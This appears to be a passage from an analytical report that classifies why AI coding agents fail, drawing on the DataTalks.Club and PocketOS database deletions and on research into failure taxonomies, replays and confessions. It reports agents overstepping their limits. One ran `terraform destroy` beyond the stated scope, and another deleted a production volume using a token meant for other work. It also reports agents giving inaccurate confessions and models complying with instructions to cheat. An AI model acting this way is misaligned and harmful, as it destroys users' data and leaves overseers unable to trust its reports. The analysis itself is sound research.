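### When repeating an instruction works

Suppose Dana repeats the second run with "Remember to keep march.csv" added at the end of her request, and this time the agent keeps the file. The new sentence repeats an instruction she had already given in the original run, so there was no gap, even though stopping the deletion by adding a sentence looks like repairing one.

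Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 scenarios for *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In each, a user sets a task with a safety rule, such as getting approval before deleting any email, talks about other things, and later asks the agent to resume the task. In some runs the user repeated the rule when asking the agent to resume, and in others the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation. The rule, task and environment were the same in both.

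After a long conversation of about 6,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when nobody had restated it, and in 1.0% when the user had. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% either way. The long conversation fits easily into the model's context window, so the rule was still available when the agent broke it. Most of these failures look like weak violations, but restating the rule in one sentence would have prevented nearly all of them.

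Repetition also helps with simpler instructions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models other tasks along with formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. When o4-mini also had five math problems to solve, it complied 66.7% of the time if the instruction was part of an ordinary request, and 92.6% of the time if the instruction was under a heading marked as important, with a reminder at the end. The two changes were tested together, so the reminder may not explain all of the improvement, but neither change added any information about the format.

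Part of the effect may have little to do with instructions. Language models usually process text in order, so they process the early words of a prompt without having seen the later ones. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that giving models the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. When the models reasoned before answering, repetition made little or no difference.

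Agent developers take advantage of this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that inserts short reminders just before the points where the agent tends to go wrong, such as when it is about to declare a job complete with an item still on its list. The reminders only repeat existing instructions.

Adding text to an agent's instructions can even prevent an act without mentioning the rule against it. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that agents working without supervision committed violations in 51.4% of runs. When the researchers also told the agents to keep a running file of what they were doing and what each decision relied on, the rate fell to 35.4%. The benefit varied by model, and gpt-oss-20b kept the file faithfully but did not improve. The added instruction didn't tell the agents how to make the choices they had been getting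 wrong, so it didn't fill a gap in their instructions.

The repair test therefore has to be combined with the earlier test for a gap, which is whether a competent reader would learn anything from the added sentence. Such a reader would learn something from "Remember to keep march.csv" in the first run but not in the second. Adding the sentence is a useful remedy in the second run, but the failure is still an instruction violation.

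The other repairs can mislead in the same way. A reworded rule may work because it is clearer, which suggests a misreading, or because it is harder to overlook, which suggests a weak violation. The marker rule that Tsuchida and colleagues reworded could be either. Adding a fact can also draw attention to an instruction. If Dana had added "march.csv is the only copy" to the second run, the agent might have spared the file, although it didn't need that fact to obey her.

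Warnings after the act give even less information about the cause of a failure. In *AgentLTL* (2026), the harness blocked tool calls that broke a rule and told the agent why. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Even for the type of rule where they did so most often, the rate was only 4.08%. An agent that stops when warned might have overlooked the rule, misread it or never received it, since a warning would help in any of these cases.

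### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who ran the site, published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

The agent did the damage with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud resources such as databases and networks from a written configuration. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file and treats any resource missing from that file as not yet created. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything the file lists.

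Grigorev was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He told the agent to add it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he insisted because sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so when the agent ran Terraform, it began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some had already been created.

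Grigorev then asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify which resources were new and delete only those duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new and old resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. Later it wrote that it could not go on as before and would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it run the command, which deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated snapshots. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it a day later.

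| Choice | Who made it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Put the new site in the existing setup | Grigorev, against the agent's advice | No failure by the agent, which followed an instruction |
| Run Terraform on the new computer | The agent, with his permission | False belief that Terraform had its record of what existed |
| Delete only the new duplicates | Grigorev | No failure; this set a limit on every later step |
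| Replace the current state file | The agent | Gap-filling or misreading, depending on what he had written |
| Switch to `terraform destroy` | The agent | Gap-filling in the choice of tool; false belief about what it would delete |
| Let the command run | Grigorev | Not the agent's choice; he shared its false belief |

Grigorev had explicitly decided to share the setup, and the agent had warned him, so the first row is not an agent error. An account of the whole incident might still list it as one, because sharing the setup made the disaster possible and the agent carried out the plan.

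The false belief in the second row came from Grigorev, who had assumed that the state file was stored remotely. The agent could have discovered the mistake. The list of resources to create was visible before Terraform began building, and when Grigorev asked about it, the agent immediately gave the right explanation.

The agent's decision to replace the state file is the hardest to classify. Grigorev wanted the agent to use the archive for a comparison, which requires reading the old file and leaving the current one alone. He does not quote his message, so it is unclear whether he said this. If he did, the agent misread him, and clearer wording would have fixed the problem. If he only told the agent where the archive was, he left the agent to decide what to do with it. Restoring a missing state file is also the standard fix, so a competent engineer could have made the same choice.

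The switch to `terraform destroy` combined a choice of tool with a choice of what to delete. Grigorev had named AWS's command-line tool for the analysis but apparently hadn't required it for the deletions, so the choice of tool was open. But he had limited the job to the duplicates, so deleting the course platform violated his instructions.

The agent's stated reason suggests that it went beyond Grigorev's limit because of a false belief. Before acting, it wrote that the resources had been created through Terraform and that Terraform should therefore remove them. That was true of the duplicates, but it makes sense as a reason only if the state file listed nothing else. If the file had listed only the duplicates, the command would have stayed within the limit. Telling the agent that the file now listed the whole course platform would therefore probably have prevented the failure. If the agent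 had known this and run the command anyway, it would have violated his instruction, but nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that it knew.

The belief was careless, since the agent had replaced the file itself. Terraform can list what it is about to destroy and wait for approval, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. Nobody had told the agent to check the list first, so skipping the check was bad gap-filling about how to do the task, much like the missing folder check in the Gemini CLI case.

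Replacing the state file and running `terraform destroy` were two faults that destroyed the platform only in combination. With the state file from the new computer, the command would probably have removed just the duplicates. The old state file was harmless until the agent ran a command that deleted everything listed in it.

Nolan's "root cause" has the same problem. If the state file had been in place from the start, there would have been no duplicates to clean up. But the file was in place by the time of the deletion, and Terraform could destroy the course platform because it had an accurate record of it.

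Grigorev's decision not to stop the command belongs in the table because stopping it would have prevented the loss. The decision was his, so it doesn't need one of the explanations used for the agent's choices. He read the agent's reasoning, found it logical, and still thought the agent was removing only the duplicates. He later accepted the blame, but that doesn't change how the agent's choices should be sorted.

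### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single command. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had a routine task in staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes staging as a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys or passwords that programs use to identify themselves. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated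 to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

PocketOS at first had only a three-month-old backup. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered everything from its own backups, within 30 minutes of contact between its chief executive and Crane.

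When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted two standing rules. The first, written in capital letters with an expletive, was never to guess. The second was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. How far such a confession counts as evidence is a separate problem, but most of the sorting can be done from the command and the rules.

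| Choice | What bore on it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How to respond to the credential mismatch | No instruction that Crane mentions | A gap about the means |
| Delete a volume to fix it | A routine task that did not call for deleting storage | Outside the gap: misreading or violation |
| Use a token from an unrelated file | The token's purpose, which was managing domains | Outside the gap: misreading or violation |
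| Treat the volume as part of staging only | Railway's documentation and the volume's ID, neither of which it checked | False belief |
| Delete without checking | The rule against guessing | Probably violation |

The mismatch left the agent with a choice. It could have reported the problem, looked for the right credentials or tried a harmless fix. Crane would have learned something useful if anyone had asked him which he preferred. An instruction such as "If a login fails, stop and tell me" would have told the agent which to do.

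The task did not leave deleting storage open as an option, since a competent engineer doesn't need to be told not to erase a volume because a password is wrong. The agent misread the task's limits if it thought they allowed the deletion, and violated them if it realized they didn't. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own statement, suggests misreading. It

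 says that agents work from an interpretation of a task, that this interpretation can drift, and that this agent came to see deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. That is plausible, though Railway had no special access to the agent's reasoning and had its own reasons to emphasize the agent's part.

This choice best fits the OECD entry's phrase about misinterpreting a routine task, but the phrase doesn't cover the rest of the table. An agent can read its task too broadly and still correctly identify the database it is deleting.

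The token resembles the colleague's password in Dana's lab, but it belonged to the company the agent was working for, so its use is less clearly forbidden. Still, PocketOS had made the token for domains and kept it in an unrelated file, and neither fact implies permission to delete storage with it. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes and says he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens but that its setup process did not make the difference obvious. On either account, PocketOS had unintentionally given the agent the power to delete volumes.

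The agent destroyed *production* data because it wrongly believed the volume was confined to staging, and Crane's customers temporarily lost their reservations as a result. A sentence such as "This volume also holds the live database" would very likely have stopped the agent.

But the agent's belief that the volume was confined to staging does not explain why it broke the rule against guessing. Even if the belief had been true, the agent would still have made an irreversible deletion based on something it hadn't checked. No agent can follow a rule against guessing to the letter, because it has to infer something at almost every step. Still, permanently deleting data on an unchecked assumption is a clear case of what the rule forbids, just as the attack on Scott Shambaugh was a clear case under a vague rule. No rule needs to be added or reworded to address this choice, because the existing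 rule was plain enough and the agent could have known that it hadn't checked.

The harness probably included the quoted rules in every prompt, since Crane says they match his project's rules and the published instructions for Cursor. But he has not published the prompts, or any reasoning from before the deletion in which the agent considered the rule and set it aside. As with Replit, the evidence supports a violation in the weak sense at most.

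The wording of the rule about git commands, by contrast, does not cover the deletion, because deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. Crane describes the rule as one against running "destructive operations", which is broader than the text the agent quoted. One could argue, as the agent did against itself, that anyone who forbids an unrequested forced update of code must also object to the unrequested deletion of a database. This is a good argument, but it supports a limit that any competent reader would have inferred from the task anyway. Counting the git rule as a second explicit instruction that the agent broke would overstate the case.

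Railway's systems did not malfunction. The command had a valid token, and Railway executed it as designed. Its web dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. That delay or a confirmation step would have saved the data, but both are barriers that would have worked whatever the agent's reason for sending the command.

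Three people could therefore call the incident a badly filled gap, a violation and a false belief, and each would be right about part of it. Each could also name a change that would have saved the database: an instruction to report login problems, obedience to the rule against guessing, or correct information about the volume. Almost any improvement along the way would have prevented the final harm, so the repair test separates these diagnoses only when an investigator applies it to a particular choice.

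If the volume had held only test data, the agent would have made the same choices and broken the same rule, but PocketOS would have lost at most an afternoon's work. Crane would then have had little reason to write about it.

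## How reliably failures can be sorted

People who disagree about the PocketOS deletion may be looking at different choices. But investigators can also label the same choice differently when working from the same record. The more often this happens, the less anyone can conclude from a published percentage or a verdict on one incident.

### Agreement on symptoms and causes

Tang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quoted messages supported each episode and discarded almost half of the episodes, leaving 16,118.

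GPT-5.4 then coded what went wrong in each episode separately from why it went wrong. Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes and misread the developer's intent in 26.95%. GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request, so in many of them the agent may have filled a gap badly. Its codes for causes only loosely match the explanations used in this report.

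| Cause in the study | Share of episodes | What it can include |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | Violations, plus other causes that the coder missed |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | Anything |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | Gap-filling and misreading |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% | Mostly false beliefs about the environment |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.47% | Added tasks and some violations |
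| Loss of earlier context | 4.30% | Malfunctions and weak violations |
| Default habit overriding a stated preference | 2.44% | Mostly violations |

To check the codes, two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes. They agreed on the symptom in 79% and on the cause in 65%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on the cause 60% of the time. When GPT-5.4 recoded 500 episodes with a separate prompt for each question, it gave the same cause as before in 61%.

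With a sample of only 100, the true rate of human agreement on causes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 74%. Still, causes should be harder to agree on than symptoms, because a conversation may not reveal them. The 26.85% with no determinable cause partly reflects Tang and colleagues' instruction that the model choose that label rather than guess.

Over thousands of episodes, random labeling errors tend to cancel out, so the totals can be more reliable than the individual labels. But the definition of the largest cause makes a systematic error likely, and that would not cancel out.

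### The leftover category

Coders use the label "instruction-following failure" when they find no other cause, so its 36.49% share depends on how well they can detect all the others. A coder could easily give Dana's fifth run this label, because the log might not show the compaction.

Tang and colleagues report that 94.18% of these attributions rest on direct evidence in the conversation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a conversation can show that a developer stated a rule and the agent broke it, but it rarely shows whether the rule was in the prompt or what the agent believed about the project.

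One of the study's examples illustrates the problem. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent changed the configuration of Cognito, Amazon's user account service. According to the developer, the change destroyed existing user data, and a later change would have done so again. The study labels this a constraint violation caused by a failure to follow instructions. But its description refers to a constraint that the agent should have *inferred* once the data loss was visible, and none of the quoted messages contains an instruction to leave the accounts alone. The first change looks more like the result of a false belief about what the new configuration would do. The agent had nothing close to an explicit limit until the developer complained furiously.

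The 36.49% could also be too low, because some violations are counted under other codes. One code covers agents that follow a default habit against a stated preference, which usually violates an instruction. The code for lost context covers any output that contradicts an earlier instruction, whether the agent had lost that instruction or failed to consult it. Adding both codes in full would raise the share to about 43%, and some of the undetermined episodes may be violations too. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on instruction violations. It is good evidence that developers often see agents break rules they have stated, but it does little to show why.

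### Why two studies show opposite trends

Mittal and colleagues started from complaints instead of sessions. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a model to find 6,623 failures, which they sorted into MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups. The largest groups are poor use of time and resources (29.0%), failure to adhere to instructions or plans (26.8%), misrepresentation (17.3%), and overstepping or misjudging the limits of the agent's authority (15.7%).

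Two of the MANDATE researchers independently labeled 95 posts, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Tang and colleagues report only percentages, but if their coders used each cause about as often as the model did, 65% agreement would correspond to a kappa of slightly over 0.5. The MANDATE coders had an easier task, because they had to identify what a user was complaining about, while coding a cause requires working out why the agent acted as it did.

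The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents are getting better at following instructions. In MANDATE, the adherence group fell from 31.43% of reported failures to 20.65%. In the coding sessions, constraint violations grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026.

Part of the difference comes from the categories. MANDATE's adherence group includes departures from the agent's own proposed plan, plans the user didn't expect, and failures to adapt when circumstances change, as well as broken instructions, so a fall in the group's share does not show that each of these became less common. Some of the session study's constraint violations would also fall outside the group. For example, if an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to, it is breaking a constraint, but MANDATE has a separate category for asking too often.

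The denominators probably matter more, because both trends are shares of all recorded failures and so depend on what else is counted. The session study includes faulty code, which became a smaller share of episodes over time. MANDATE excludes failures that only reflect a lack of ability, but it includes agents that keep running without making progress. Complaints about wasted time and resources made up a growing share of its reports.

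An invented example shows how the same change in behavior could produce both trends.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Broken instructions | 30 | 20 |
| Faulty code (counted only in sessions) | 70 | 30 |
| Running without progress (counted only on Reddit) | 70 | 80 |
| Broken instructions as a share of session failures | 30% | 40% |
| Broken instructions as a share of Reddit failures | 30% | 20% |

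In this example, agents break a third fewer instructions in the later period, yet one study would report a rise and the other a fall. The real figures are consistent with this explanation, since Tang and colleagues found that total episodes per developer message declined. They do not report whether constraint violations per message also declined.

The sources also differ in which failures they capture. People post on Reddit about failures that seem unusual or infuriating, so they may stop posting about ignored instructions once they are used to them, while a developer in a session still has to correct each one. Mittal and colleagues found almost no relation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many of 73 experienced users had encountered it. They suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by delegating larger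 tasks. Testing this would require knowing how many instructions agents received and what fraction they broke, which neither study measured.

### What AgentRx and Aegis merge

Researchers who study benchmark runs usually have better records than a chat log. *AgentRx* covers 170 failed runs, with the messages, tool calls and tool outputs for each. Annotators looked for the first failure the agent did not recover from and gave it one of nine labels. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts 142 failed runs into six types by the first step that went wrong.

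| Explanation used here | Closest labels in *AgentRx* | Closest labels in *Aegis* |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Under-specified user intent | None |
| Misreading | Intent–plan misalignment | User instruction following failure |
| False belief | Misinterpretation of tool output; invention of new information | State awareness failure; navigation failure; tool output processing failure |
| Instruction violation | Instruction/plan adherence failure | Domain rule violation; user instruction following failure |
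| Malfunction | System failure | None |

AgentRx's adherence label covers breaking a user's instruction, breaking company policy and departing from the agent's own plan. Dana's agent would get the same label for skipping a step that only its own plan required as for deleting a file she had told it to keep. The label "invention of new information" covers both false beliefs and some badly filled gaps. For example, an agent that makes up a transfer amount because the user gave none may have no false belief about its surroundings. None of the nine labels fits a failure caused by compaction removing an instruction, because "system failure" is limited to problems such as an unreachable service.

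Aegis has no label for gaps because every task in its benchmarks has an expected result. Its "domain rule violation" covers both making a forbidden change to a flight booking and telling a customer that an allowed change is forbidden. In either case, the agent could have misread the rule, been wrong about the ticket or failed to apply a rule it had understood. Song, Su and colleagues found that the models applied the rules correctly when given them without the rest of the task, which suggests that many of these cases were weak violations.

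Labeling only the first failure also hides later ones. Song, Su and colleagues at first recorded no failures to follow user instructions by GPT-4.1 in 30 airline tasks and 30 retail tasks. After they changed the tools to prevent other errors, it failed to follow instructions in two of the airline tasks and three of the retail tasks. Its earlier runs had gone wrong before it reached the point where it would break an instruction, so the increase did not mean that it had become less obedient.

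Three AgentRx annotators labeled 30 runs with an average kappa of 0.89, much higher than in the studies of real users. They had fuller records, and each run needed only one label for one critical failure. They also worked on benchmark tasks, where it is clearer what the agent should have done. High agreement shows that people can apply the checklist consistently, but they could all be making the same mistake, such as labeling a failure as disobedience when the agent had lost the instruction.

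Automated judges are much less reliable at assigning the same labels. AgentRx's best configurations matched the human category in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. On its retail tasks, a judge that had only the checklist used adherence failure as a catch-all. A judge that also had a log of broken rules and mismatched data did better overall, but neither judge correctly identified any cases of under-specified intent, the most common human label on those tasks. Statistics from automated judges could therefore miss many badly filled gaps and make agents look more disobedient than they are. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, GPT-5.1 working alone attributed failures with only 18.15% accuracy, though newer models probably do better.

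### Logs and replays

Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes in the session study caused damage that was hard to reverse, so the study's agreement figures are weak evidence of how well investigators can explain a serious incident such as a deleted database. Explaining a single incident of that kind depends on what evidence survives.

A chat log shows what the user said and how the agent replied, but it often omits what the agent did in between. In the session study, GPT-5.4's most common reason for rejecting a candidate episode was that the agent might have taken the supposedly missing action outside the visible log. A full record of prompts and tool results is much more useful because it shows whether the model received a rule and what the tools returned.

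Even a complete record shows only what happened before the deletion, and some of those events may have had nothing to do with it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate causes from coincidences by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before the choice, changing one thing in the history the model sees, and letting the run continue.

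To carry out the repair test on a real agent, an investigator could put "Keep march.csv" back into the summary from Dana's fifth run and continue the run 20 times, then do the same with the summary unchanged. If the file survived in 19 of the runs with the line and two of those without it, the missing line would explain the deletion. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length added instead, would show whether any added text has a similar effect. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a similar method that edits only the model's input at one decision and distinguishes missing information from information buried among other text. A missing instruction roughly corresponds to a malfunction, and a buried one to a weak violation.

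The unchanged reruns guard against crediting an edit with a success that would have happened anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 78 failed runs, chosen because the agent had failed the same task repeatedly. With nothing changed, 16 of the 78 succeeded in at least two of five attempts.

Canale and Soulis built a benchmark from 62 of the more stable failures. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The model's score is the resulting success rate minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Current models can often find a step that rescues a run, but Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair may not correct the earliest cause.

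Restored runs can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, which arose because the saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls would fail. The final scores did not change, and the test used a fixed script instead of a model, so the effect on real investigations is unknown.

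### Reasoning from before the act

Many investigators cannot rerun the agent but have its written reasoning. Reasoning from before an act is valuable because the agent wrote it before knowing the outcome. If the agent quotes Dana's order to keep march.csv there, the model almost certainly had that order, but if the agent never mentions it, the model may not have had it or may have overlooked it.

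There is also some evidence that this reasoning helps determine what agents do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. When the researchers inserted the reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's action followed the inserted reasoning.

But text can influence a choice without fully explaining it. In the same study, changes in individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the agent's preferred action. Likewise, in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, the model's descriptions of its surroundings changed much more than its actions.

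Suppose Dana's agent writes "the backup folder has a complete copy" just before it deletes the original. The statement is good evidence that the agent was working from that belief, but someone would have to replay the run with the fact corrected to show whether the belief explains the deletion.

### What a confession is worth

The Replit and PocketOS agents wrote confessions that journalists quoted widely. Unlike a human witness, a model carries nothing over from the moment of its choice except what remains in the prompt. When a user demands an explanation, the model has to infer what happened from the history, much as an outside investigator would. It can quote its earlier reasoning if that is still in the prompt. Otherwise it is proposing an explanation after reading an accusation.

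Recent experiments suggest that models explain their own failures fluently whether or not the explanations are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a young writer, then explained their answers after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the setup in only four of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, often admitting to stereotyping, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts. The study concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of how the model reached its judgment.

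Models can produce excuses just as readily. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 plainly wrong actions by another agent as sensible choices, such as ways to save money, and Gemini justified 19. The samples are small and two of the models are old. Neither experiment asked an agent to explain its own destructive command, but together they suggest that the question strongly affects the answer. Models tend to criticize themselves when they have just learned of their mistake, but to justify an action when asked to explain it.

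An investigator can still learn from a confession by separating its claims and checking each one.

| Claim | What could confirm it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: a rule required permission for changes | The rules file | Correct |
| Replit: a rollback was impossible | Trying one | False |
| Replit: the agent "panicked" | Reasoning from before the command | Unverified |
| PocketOS: a rule forbade guessing | The project's rules | Correct, according to Crane |
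| PocketOS: a rule about git commands also counted against it | The wording of the rule | Doubtful, since deleting a volume is not a git command |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning from before the command | Unverified |

The confessions add little to the confirmed claims, which are about rules that anyone could look up. Both agents also made matters sound worse than they were. Replit's agent wrongly said the data was beyond recovery, and the PocketOS agent read a rule too broadly, so that it prohibited what the agent had done. A confession is normally good evidence because people rarely invent accusations against themselves, but these agents had no obvious interest in protecting themselves, and both had just received an angry demand for an explanation.

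An agent's confession helps to sort a failure only if the agent would have written something different if the cause had been different. An agent that lost Dana's order to keep march.csv through compaction could read her complaint and write "I ignored your instruction to keep march.csv." An agent that had the order all along could write the same sentence. Summer Yue's agent admitted to violating her instruction, although it had probably disappeared from the agent's prompt.

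The evidence that Replit's agent violated an instruction is mainly Lemkin's rule and the command that broke it, so setting aside the agent's confession changes little.

The PocketOS verdict depends more on the agent's confession, which is the main evidence that it believed the volume belonged only to staging. That belief is plausible, since an agent trying to fix a test system has no evident reason to delete live data. But the agent may never have considered what else the volume held and simply failed to check. The finding that it broke the rule against guessing is more secure, because a record of its commands could show whether it looked up the volume before deleting it.

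Someone with access to the agent could test a confession by copying the run several times from just before the user's demand. They would accuse some copies of breaking a rule, ask others neutrally what happened, and suggest an innocent mistake to the rest. Anthropic's private-note test on Mythos 5 showed that such wording can matter. If one copy reports panic and another says it misunderstood the rule, neither account is strong evidence. Even if all the copies agree, they could be making the same plausible guess from the same log.

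## What each category implies about whose choice it was

Suppose an investigator has good logs and sorts all five of Dana's runs correctly. Dana now knows why march.csv disappeared each time, but not yet whose choice each deletion was. People often go straight from "the agent ignored me" to "it wasn't my choice", but that conclusion needs an argument.

A choice counts as a person's if they made it or if it falls within discretion they gave to someone else. Calling a choice "the agent's" means only that it arose at the agent's step and that no person's instruction or delegation covers it. This doesn't imply that a language model can deserve blame, or settle whether the company that built the agent should be held responsible for the result.

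### Filled gaps

In the first run, Dana asked for space and the agent picked March. The argument that this choice was hers has four premises.

1. The task required someone to choose an export.
2. Dana left that choice open and asked the agent to do the task.
3. People who delegate a task hand over the choices that it requires and that their request leaves open.
4. A choice within that discretion counts as the choice of the person who handed it over.

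Voting by proxy illustrates the fourth premise. A shareholder who lets a friend vote her shares as he sees fit can't say afterward that she didn't vote. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that visit websites for a user. As long as the agent stays within the scope the user authorized, the user is exercising her own entitlement through it, but an agent that exceeds that scope violates the relationship.

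But Dana never thought about March. *The Interposition Problem*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, makes this point with the example of a user who tells an assistant to handle his inbox for a week. The assistant sends a reply that commits him to a meeting, a financial arrangement or a public position. The post argues that he authorized the assistant but "did not author that decision".

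The example combines different kinds of choices. "Handle my inbox" doesn't ordinarily cover borrowing money, so an assistant that does so has not filled a gap, and the choice isn't the user's because he never handed it over. But anyone who hands over an inbox can expect the assistant to accept some invitations, so accepting a meeting is the user's choice even though he never thought about that particular one. Similarly, a diner who tells the waiter to bring whatever is good has ordered the trout he is served, even though he never thought about trout.

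The diner knew that he was leaving the choice of dish to the waiter. Dana also knew, or would have known after a moment's thought, that the agent would have to choose an export to remove. She may not have known that it would also choose between moving the file to the trash and erasing it permanently, and it is odd to say that she handed over a choice she didn't know existed. But people delegate partly to avoid learning about such choices, like the farmer who never thinks about the horse's feed. Delegation seems to cover unforeseen choices when little depends on them, and to cover them less clearly as the stakes rise. The choice of March was therefore Dana's by delegation, but the choice to erase the file permanently was much less clearly hers.

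A client who lets her architect pick the tiles can still complain that he picked ugly ones, but not that he defied her.

### Gaps left on purpose

Some users leave a choice open because they would rather not be seen to make it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

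In the first study, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves and three groups delegated the reports to a simple program. People in the first delegating group wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll. Those in the second chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program, and those in the third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, also let participants decline to delegate. Honesty rates were nearly the same in both studies.

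| Who or what reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues scored the dial strictly, counting any position other than "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when they compared the size of the reports instead, and when they relabeled the dial. People who set only a goal cheated more than people who wrote rules.

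Köbis and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. A rule-writer who wants to cheat has to specify that a 1 is reported as a 6, while someone setting the dial never has to mention a false report. This explanation is reasonable, but two of their results fit it less well. They predicted that in the second study more people would delegate when the program offered deniability, but about half delegated with every type of program. Participants apparently used deniability when they had it but didn't seek it out. Questions about their moral emotions also produced no clear pattern.

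A dial is also very different from a loosely worded request. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate among rule-writers. Outside raters put the share at 40%. The 15% figure therefore doesn't justify suspecting everyone who gives a coding agent a vague goal.

The dial also didn't leave open whether to cheat. The program could raise the payment only by misreporting rolls, so "maximize profit" required it to misreport them. At the middle positions, the program still had a gap to fill, because it had to pick which rolls to inflate. But the participants had ordered the inflation. They chose it as fully as the people who wrote it out in rules, though they may have felt better about it.

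People sometimes seem to leave gaps in their instructions on purpose. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to raise his rating from 3.9 to 4.5 by Friday and says he doesn't want to know how. If honest reviews can't raise it that much by Friday, he has practically ordered fake ones. If they can, his request leaves a gap about the means, and a competent reader would normally take it to exclude fraud. His remark about not wanting to know makes that reading harder to defend. He can't use his ignorance of the method to show that someone else made the choice, because he arranged not to know.

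A human employee who gets such a hint has to decide whether to act on it. In the two cheating tasks that Köbis and colleagues used, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these instructions. Those models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The more readily an agent acts on hints, the less the person who gave the hint can excuse themselves by saying the agent decided for itself.

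### Approval by not intervening

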